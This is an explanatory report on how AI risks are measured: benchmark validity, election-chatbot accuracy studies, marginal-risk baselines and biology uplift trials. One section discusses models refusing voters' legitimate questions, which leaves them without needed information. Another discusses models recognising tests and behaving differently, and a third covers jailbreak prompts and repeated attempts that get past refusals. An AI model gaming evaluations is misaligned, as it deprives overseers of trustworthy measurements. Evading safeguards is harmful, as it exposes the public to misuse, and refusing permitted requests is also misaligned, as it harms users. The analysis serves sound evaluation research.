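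Short lists can also affect what people study. Jackson and colleagues limit their agenda to cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, and leave out job losses and algorithmic bias. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first edition covered. They say they wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other work, including that of a UN scientific panel. They kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so a narrower scope does not have to exclude slow harms.

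Omissions can also spread from one list of risks to another. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators who adopt a company's categories save years of work, but they may also leave out risks that the company omitted for its own reasons.

These arguments justify a short list of risks that can stop a model's release. They give much weaker support for measuring only those risks, because a test can be useful even when nobody has agreed on a threshold. OpenAI could publish the results of a persuasion test with every new model without promising to halt anything at a particular score. Outsiders could then see whether the models were becoming more persuasive, and would have evidence if they later wanted to argue for a threshold.

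## What an AI safety benchmark score stands for

A persuasion score published with every new model would help outsiders only if they knew what it implied for the model's users. Readers tend to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of how the model will behave with the public, but people who accept the score can still disagree about the forecast.

### Similar enough to count

In *Put to the Test*, Stark and Marres define a test as an attempt to reveal properties or capacities that may be unknown. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a dispute over one such property, the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north, towards the Soviet Union. Critics accepted the measurements of where the test missiles had landed, but argued that differences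 in gravity along the wartime route could push the missiles off target, an objection that more test firings at Kwajalein could not have answered.

Another sociologist, Trevor Pinch, made the general point in 1993 that people can learn about ordinary use from a test only if they accept that the test conditions are similar enough. No test matches use in every respect, so somebody has to judge which differences matter. Anyone who dislikes a result can therefore dispute the similarity without disputing the measurements.

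### Chatbots before the midterms

Anthropic did this in November 2026, over a study of how chatbots answer questions about voting. A firm working for an American nonprofit took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to seven AI products. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave inaccurate or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

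McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes Anthropic's reply. The company said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through an API, which lets programmers send prompts to a model from their own software. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API answers against its website answers and found them comparable.

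Anyone can test whether a benchmark result holds for a public chatbot by typing in the same questions. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes such a check from 2024. Experts, including election officials, had rated more than 130 answers that journalists obtained from five models through APIs, and found many of them inaccurate. Meta and Google objected that their public chatbots would do better, so the journalists put six of the questions to four public chatbots. Meta AI replied with a link to a federal website and Gemini suggested a Google search, which was not very informative but was not wrong. ChatGPT and Claude improved on some of their API answers. For example, GPT-4 had answered through the API that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, while ChatGPT correctly explained that Texas bans clothing that promotes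 a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place.

Six questions are too few to measure an error rate. The retest also changed both the interface and the model, since the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4. Still, the companies' objection was at least partly right in 2024, and it is plausible for some products in 2026. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that voting information compiled with state and local officials was now available in ChatGPT. A researcher who used only the API would probably miss it. For Claude, the nonprofit's comparison is better evidence than Anthropic's suggestion that something may have been switched off, though the comparison was internal and "comparable" is a judgement about similarity.

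Anthropic had also tested Claude on the midterms, with more than 600 prompts. It measured how often its models searched the web before answering (92% of the time for one model and 95% for another) and concluded that users were getting up-to-date information. These rates don't contradict the nonprofit's figures, because a model can search the web and still report the wrong deadline.

The number of bad answers depends heavily on what researchers count as bad. Of the voting answers, 13.9% contained an error, but the nonprofit judged that only 5.9% could mislead someone, for example into missing a deadline. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), from the disinformation research organisation ISD, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could seriously mislead a voter. Another 16% were accurate but left out something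 useful, such as a deadline. One could honestly report a failure rate of 12%, 29% or 45% from the same answers. In tests in three states, reported by CyberScoop, the error rate of two models fell to zero in 2026, yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time.

Refusals are also hard to score. In the nonprofit's study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish met with a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A benchmark that scores refusals as safe would give credit for the refusals among these, although they leave voters without information they need, such as when to register.

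NPR also ran its own test, in which it posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. A tester who stopped after the first reply would have recorded a 100% refusal rate. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic added that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Both replies are about how often the tested situation arises, which most benchmarks do not measure.

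### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including tests for bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They searched preprints and the papers of the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for "benchmark" with words such as "safety" or "fairness", and removed papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark. They classified the remaining benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches revealed no new practices, and they classified 50 more to confirm this. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

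| What the benchmark does | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Tests only known risks, defined in advance | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 |
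| Gives a principled basis for those degrees | 14 |

Of the 40 benchmarks that went beyond known and defined risks, 33 tested for new forms of a familiar danger, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one got past a model's safeguards. Five tested for problems that researchers knew from other fields but seldom treated as safety issues, such as models failing on data unlike their training data. Only two tested for unforeseen behaviour.

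The percentages are less reliable than the counts make them seem, and Yu and colleagues call them indicative. Stopping when no new practices turn up is a good way to find every kind of practice, but it does not produce a random sample for estimating how common each kind is. The figure of 170 also follows partly from what a benchmark is, because a fixed set of questions can hardly cover dangers that nobody has thought of. This is more a reason to add other methods, such as letting people attack a model freely, than a fault in the 170.

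Pass/fail scoring is defensible for some harms, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent, where a grade between pass and fail adds little. It works badly when a mild insult and a death threat get the same score. Reporting the figure of 72 without saying what the benchmark leaves out is the hardest to excuse, because its designers could list the omissions in an afternoon.

### Multiplying by how often people ask

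To connect a score with ordinary use, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of all requests that are of that kind:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They take refusal rates from the benchmark built on AIR 2024's categories, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the results are:

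| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Not refused, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

For sexual content, the estimate is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or 1,150 in 100,000. The model refused requests about sex and about violence at similar rates, but the estimate for sexual content is almost ten times the estimate for violence, mainly because people ask for sexual content 7.5 times as often.

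A short version of this table in the paper's main text mistakenly swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. It leaves each category's prevalence in place, so the results don't follow from the numbers beside them. With the refusal rates as printed, the formula would give about 900 per 100,000 for sexual content and 150 for violence, but the printed results are equivalent to 120 and 1,150. The paper's full table of 20 models has the figures the right way round, so the mistake is probably clerical. But a reader who trusted the short table would conclude that violence was ten times as frequent a problem as sexual content, when the reverse is true. Swapping only the refusal rates would not have changed the order, because the difference in prevalence is so much larger.

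Even the correct ranking depends on counting every request that gets past a refusal as equally bad. If an average reply about violence did more than about ten times as much harm as an average reply with sexual content, violence would rank first. Self-harm would need a factor of about 1,000 to rank first, which is not absurd if one reply contributes to a death and another is an erotic story. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that frequency is not risk, since a rare catastrophe can matter more than a common nuisance.

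The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts under the same label. This is Pinch's similarity problem again. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" included both practical planning and fictional role-play. If the benchmark's prompts are mostly about planning an attack and users mostly want help with a thriller, the benchmark's refusal rate is a poor predictor of how often the model refuses users. Answering the thriller writer may also do no harm.

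### Putting a weight on harm

In a worked example about copyright, Yu and colleagues add severity by estimating what a chatbot service might pay in damages each year. Their imaginary service has 1,000 users a day, who send ten prompts each, or 3.65 million prompts a year. About 1% of prompts use a known trick for getting round safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo gave way to 0.6% of such prompts about copyright in a benchmark. Roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements reach court, judging by the ratio of American copyright cases to takedown notices, and a typical award is $31,591. The product is

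3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

which Yu and colleagues round to the order of $10,000. They present it as an illustration, and admit that the 1% covers tricks on every subject because nobody knows what share of them concern copyright.

A more serious objection is that the figure for awards is an average on a logarithmic scale. That describes a typical award well, but an expected annual cost should be calculated from the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull up. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is around $400,000 and the annual cost is about 13 times their estimate, with no change in the benchmark's failure rate.

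Their newest example tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. An AI model graded the replies on five counselling skills, such as showing empathy, and agreed with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. Yu and colleagues then weighted the shortcomings by severity and by the estimated number of conversations. For suicide attempts that caused an injury, the resulting "burden" was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

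GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden is much larger than Claude Sonnet 5's mostly because more people use ChatGPT than Claude. Both models fell below "good" in 12.5% of cases, but Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had 46,200 relevant interactions a month and a burden of 15,900, while Claude Sonnet 5 had 2,300 interactions and a burden of 1,200. GPT-5.6 Sol did better per interaction, with a burden of about 0.34 compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5.

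As with deaths per ton and deaths per miner, the two figures are useful to different people. A health official deciding which company to press first would want the total, because improving the more popular chatbot would help more teenagers. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. A parent who saw only the factor of 14 in a headline would probably choose the wrong chatbot.

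### Right once or right every time

The scoring rule can change a verdict even when nobody disputes the questions or the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants. When the models had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%.

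Much of the drop from a model's single-try score to its consistency score is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it gets four answers in a row right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The single-try score is the relevant one for a person who asks one question and can check the answer, but an engineer who wants a model to process invoices overnight unsupervised should care more about consistency.

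The choice of questions affected both scores. Kelly and colleagues began each family with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and kept it only if a failure would look absurd to a reviewer. The exam is therefore a good way to find embarrassing weaknesses, 73% of which involved seeing things in pictures. It doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and it probably makes them look less reliable than they are.

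Kelly and colleagues were testing ability, but the same arithmetic is harsher for safety, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one. But a determined attacker will change the approach, so a model with a 99% refusal rate can be safe with careless users and still comply with a harmful request from someone who patiently tries different approaches.

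### Whether the score measures safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Yu and colleagues think safety scores lose it in stages, because researchers first turn an idea such as "bias" into a set of prompts and then turn the replies into a number. In their example, a benchmark prompt describes a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks who has had healthy habits recently. A model that names the slim patient shows prejudice, but one that doesn't may still give obese patients worse advice when they describe their symptoms, since a real consultation involves medical facts and a longer conversation.

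Safety scores may also reflect mainly a model's general capabilities. Yu and colleagues cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, for this point. If it is true, a company could present every larger model as safer without having worked on safety. General ability does dominate many other tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the rest.

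Refusal rates don't fit this pattern, at least among the 20 models in Yu and colleagues' full table. GPT-4o refused 53% of harmful requests, while an early version of the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 64%. The smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 71% and the larger one 65%. These scores therefore don't simply measure ability. By contrast, a more capable model will probably get more questions about voting deadlines right.

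A safety score that rises with capability can still be useful. A voter who gets the correct deadline from a model is better off whether the company improved its safeguards or just built a better model. The link is a problem when someone uses the score to show that safety work is keeping up with capability, because capability alone may have raised the score.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a missile flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to limit their pollution properly only during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to, if its training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. Models'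 written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks artificial.

Such a remark does not prove that the model would have behaved worse with a real user. To test that, researchers would have to compare its behaviour on similar tasks, some of which it takes for tests and some of which it doesn't. But adding more prompts, the usual defence of a benchmark, is less convincing when the model can recognise a test. If all 12,000 prompts have the same artificial tone, their number makes the measurement more precise, but they still measure only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

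Prompts taken from real conversations should help, and Yu and colleagues recommend them for other reasons. The voting study similarly used the wording of Google searches. Such prompts are harder to find for the worst dangers, because researchers have no collection of ordinary conversations in which people ask for help with a pandemic virus.

### What better tests would cost

Yu and colleagues turn their ten recommendations into a checklist and mark how much effort each item takes. Stating which risks a benchmark excludes and reporting a margin of error take little effort. Testing whole conversations, or rewording prompts to see if the score changes, takes more. Continually monitoring what people ask and regularly getting feedback from the communities that suffer a harm take the most.

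They also want researchers to record exactly which model and which graders produced a score. For example, Zeng and colleagues reported that the model DBRX Instruct refused 15% of the requests in the AIR 2024 benchmark, but Yu and colleagues reproduce leaderboard figures that put the same model at 25%. The gap could come from a change in the grading or in how the testers ran the model, and a reader can't tell which from the percentages alone.

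Even if designers knew how often people make each kind of request, they would still need enough prompts in each category to measure its refusal rate precisely. Yu and colleagues suggest that designers could choose prompts in proportion to real requests to make the overall score more meaningful. Suppose a benchmark covered only the four kinds of request in the Claude 3 Haiku table and had 12,000 prompts, as many as AILuminate's official set. With WildChat's proportions, about 10,300 prompts would concern sexual content and only 87 would concern self-harm, so the margin of error for self-harm could exceed 10 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also suggest a better option, which is to keep enough prompts in each category and print each category's estimated frequency beside its refusal rate.

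It is less clear that anyone should turn benchmark scores into probabilities of harm. Jackson and colleagues explain that methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption fits language models poorly, because people can use them for almost anything and their errors can look like good answers. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear analysts also know their estimates are incomplete, and use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk. This is a fair description of careful practice, but nuclear engineering also produced the Reactor Safety Study, whose rough estimates reached the public as a reassuring comparison with the risk from meteorites. Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation for AI that avoids exact probabilities, reports broad bands of risk and states its assumptions.

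Yu and colleagues also want safety margins, like those engineers use, to allow for what a benchmark misses. The factor of 100 that toxicologists use would be too large here, since it would turn a 1% failure rate into certain failure. A smaller factor might be sensible, but choosing one is a policy judgement, and researchers have little evidence of how much worse models behave in use than in tests.

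Feedback from the people affected could change the scores. In research that Yu and colleagues describe, men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. A benchmark that settles such disagreements by majority vote measures what most of its raters find toxic, and its designers can change the result by recruiting different raters. Asking more groups costs money, and Yu and colleagues concede that expensive standards could favour already well-funded research teams.

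Companies have a further advantage because they hold the records of what people ask. Anthropic took its figure of 0.01% for voting requests from one week of its own conversations. Outside researchers who want the equivalent figure for self-harm have to either rely on a public collection such as WildChat, whose users may not be typical, or ask the company whose model they are judging.

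## The baselines against which an AI model's added risk is judged

Even a complete record of what people ask a model would not show how much danger the model adds, because some of them could have got the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the part that the model adds:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Developers can estimate the risk with the model by testing it, but the risk without it depends on the baseline, which is what they assume people would use instead. The baseline could be nothing, a search engine, the AI models already available, or a model that a competitor is about to release.

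Suppose 1,000 amateurs try to break into a company's computer network and 50 succeed with the help of a new model.

| What the amateurs would otherwise use | Successes without the new model | Successes it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1 | 49 |
| A search engine | 10 | 40 |
| The best existing model | 45 | 5 |
| A rival's model, due next month | 50 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, and all four answers are correct.

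An increase of five over the previous model can also be part of a much larger total increase. Suppose the new model is the company's eighth, and each one has let five more amateurs succeed than the one before, starting from the ten who succeed with a search engine. A company that worried only about releases that add more than ten successes would have approved all eight, even though 40 more amateurs now succeed than before the first release.

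Whether a rival's future model is the right baseline depends partly on who is deciding. Suppose two companies have equally capable models ready, and each is sure that the other will release. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, but when both release, the number of successful break-ins rises from 45 to 50. A company that controls only its own model is right to count its added risk as zero, since holding back alone would prevent no break-ins. But a government that could stop both releases should count the five extra break-ins.

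### From open models to company policies

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a way to assess the risk that open release adds. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an analyst should specify the threat, work out the existing risk and defences, and only then present evidence of the added risk. The analyst should also assess how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor's team examined earlier work on the dangers of open models and in many cases found the evidence lacking.

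Kapoor and colleagues let analysts compare open release with the status quo, or with a hypothetical baseline in which the company offers the same model only through its own service. In the second case, they wanted analysts to check how well the company's safeguards work rather than assume that a closed model is safe. They also expected defences to improve in response to new risks, sometimes with the help of open models.

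*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with open and closed models that people could already use. OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight than usual because it would have few ways to intervene after releasing the model.

Reflection AI, an American developer, went further with its first open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models, but the runner-up scored 60.7%. A score of 31% would have beaten the median expert. The rating therefore depends on using similar models, rather than human experts, as the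 baseline.

A comparison that is fair on release day can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply. But it warns that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and it recommends setting triggers for retesting the model. In one test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models, but these refusals protect the public only from people who don't retrain the model.

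### Promises that depend on rivals

Baselines also affect what companies promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company, regardless of other companies' behaviour, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the combined risk from all developers as what matters to society. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but its "competitor-contingent commitments" aim to keep it in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. The safeguards Anthropic commits to therefore depend partly on what its rivals do. The company still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

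Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers had easily taken the promise to be firmer than it was. GovAI worried that other companies would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

That worry is reasonable. If every large developer promised to adopt strict safeguards once the others had, they could all adopt the safeguards or all go without them, and nobody would have broken a promise. Such conditional promises can still help a group of willing companies that can check on each other, since none would have to fear being the only one to slow down. They are much less useful when each company has to guess what the others are doing in private.

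### Trials of uplift in biology

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when a model helps them. Researchers measure it by giving some participants a model and others only the baseline tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which covered seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company chose the internet as its baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. In the trial before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25%,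 users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 42%, and users of Opus 4 an average of 63%. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift from Opus 4.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times, or 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but so close to the upper limit that Anthropic would not rule out the danger. Outside experts had found that Opus 4 increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards, although its *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that it had not determined that the model needed them. Several other companies took similar precautions in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

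The baseline made the upper threshold impossible to reach. Since the internet group averaged 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have meant an uplift of 4 times, or 75 points. The ratio was also sensitive to error in that average, which Anthropic gave as plus or minus 13 points. The Opus 4 group's 63% was more than five times the internet group's average if the true average was 12%, but only 1.7 times if it was 38%.

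Anthropic's choice of the internet over its own previous model made Opus 4 look more dangerous. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times over the internet. Measured against that model, Opus 4's uplift would have been roughly

2.53 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 1.65

which is comfortably below 2.8. A company that always compared a new model with its last one could have seen the same plans and found much less reason to add safeguards.

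Four later studies used other tasks and comparisons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set novices difficult problems that they could solve in writing or on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected 527 non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, to test an Amazon model before release. Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. These are the results for biology:

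| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Internet | Score for a written plan | 63%, against 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Accuracy on problems | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completing a series of laboratory tasks | 5.2%, against 6.6% (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
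| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people with limited training | Search engine | Expert ratings of a written plan | No "material" uplift |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Kimi K3 | Score for a written plan | Mean 0.4, against 6.6; both medians zero |

### Written answers and laboratory work

The trials by Zhang's and Hong's teams both used leading models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, so differences in the models' abilities cannot explain much of the gap between their results. Differences in the tasks explain more. A novice can copy a model's correct answer into a written test, but in a laboratory the novice also needs manual skill and has to notice when the advice is wrong. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

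Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the written trial, the models alone often did better than novices using them. Experienced users might therefore gain more than these trials suggest, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The results of the laboratory trial could be described in several ways. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI seemed to reduce the success rate slightly. But so few people succeeded that the results are also compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

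Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate for a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This makes some benefit likely, but the pooled analysis is weaker evidence than a planned test because they chose it after seeing the results. The trial can fairly be described as finding "no significant difference" or "probably a modest benefit", but not as showing that AI does not help novices.

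An earlier laboratory experiment by Anthropic in 2024 had only eight participants and found no sign of uplift. The tasks were fairly basic, and all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so the model had little room to improve on the baseline.

### When the comparison is another model

Reflection AI's trial had the opposite problem. Seventeen of its 20 participants scored zero, so most of the scores could not show any difference between Beam and Kimi K3. The Kimi group's average score was more than 16 times the Beam group's. But one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi group's average falls from 6.6 to about 1.

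Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial cannot establish that, because every participant had a model. With so few participants, it gives only weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. To find out whether the person who scored 56 did so because of Kimi, Reflection would have needed to know how similar people score without any model. The many scores of zero are mildly reassuring about typical novices, but less so about the unusual novices who are the main concern.

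Gupta and colleagues included a group without a model and set their standard in advance. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. For uplift to count as material, the difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale. It had to meet both conditions when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to revise plans they had written without it. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

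Fixing a rule in advance prevents a company from choosing a flattering standard afterwards. But under this rule, a model could greatly help people who start from nothing and still not count as giving material uplift, because it does little for people who already have a plan. Gupta and colleagues report the effects on these two groups separately, and find that they went in opposite directions for at least one kind of attack.

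### Novices, experts and ratios

All these trials studied people with limited training, but they set the limits differently. Gupta's biology participants needed at least one relevant college course, while Reflection recruited people with no scientific education beyond school. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing uplift figures from different designs and recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. Governments and similarly equipped groups may gain less from a model in relative terms, because they already have skilled staff, but more in absolute terms.

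Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a skilled team's chance from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance triples and the team's rises by a quarter, but the novice gains 0.2 percentage points while the team gains 10. A newspaper could report either "AI triples the danger from amateurs" or "AI helps experts most". As with deaths per ton and deaths per miner, the choice between a ratio and a difference depends on the question being asked. Forecasting the number of completed projects also requires knowing how many novices and teams try. If 50 novices tried for every skilled team, the model would add as many successes among novices as among teams.

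### Fixed and moving baselines

Without a baseline, almost any useful tool looks dangerous. If Hong and colleagues had studied only people with AI, they would have reported that four novices completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks with its help, without knowing that five people did so with the internet. In the Amazon study, experts judged the model's instruction to be expert standard in 19% of the biology plans, yet the model gave no material uplift over a search engine. Restricting a model based on such a figure alone could deprive students and scientists of a useful tool without making an attack much harder.

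A company that uses a moving baseline may never find a release dangerous, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Anthropic came close to this in a test of whether models could answer unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. It treated a score similar to that of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence that a new model was safe. Opus 4 scored 45% and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, though the test's designers expected human experts to score only about 10%. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold, and it did not rely heavily on the result.

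A company can stop the drift by fixing the baseline at a date and keeping to it, so that a series of small increases in risk still adds up. Anthropic measured the danger from its 2025 models against what people could do with the tools of 2023, and its 2026 policy gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's "net new" criterion similarly uses a baseline of about 2021.

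A baseline fixed to a past year gets harder to reproduce over time. The control group in Anthropic's trial used the internet of 2025, not 2023. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, and four of the 76 people in their internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally. An old baseline is also a poor guide to whether a particular model should be released. If people can download an equally capable model for free, withholding a new one may do little for safety, even if both would have seemed very dangerous in 2023.

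Developers can publish both comparisons. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes Anthropic's new risk reports as an attempt to be candid about the overall danger even when a particular model adds little to it. In such a report, the invented company would state that its eighth model lets 40 more amateurs succeed than a search engine would, but only five more than its seventh. If a government thought 40 was too many, the second figure would show that blocking the eighth model would prevent only five of those break-ins. To prevent the other 35, the government would have to restrict models that people already use or get companies to secure their networks better.

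## Present harms and catastrophe in the public argument over AI

The companies that measured uplift had already decided that help with weapons was a danger worth measuring. In the public argument over AI, people disagree about whether dangers of that size should come first. Some critics say that talk of human extinction takes attention and money from discrimination, bad working conditions and surveillance. Their opponents say that a government that acts only on documented harms will miss the ones it most needs to prevent. Each side accuses the other of deciding what "AI risk" means before anyone has looked at the evidence.

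Extinction is the main example of an existential risk, the possibility of an event that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made a similar complaint that month, and called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect several such statements. The reasoning behind them runs roughly as follows:

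1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of what would otherwise go to the harms AI is doing now.
3. Those harms are certain and extinction is speculative, so present harms have the better claim.

Therefore talk of extinction leaves people worse protected.

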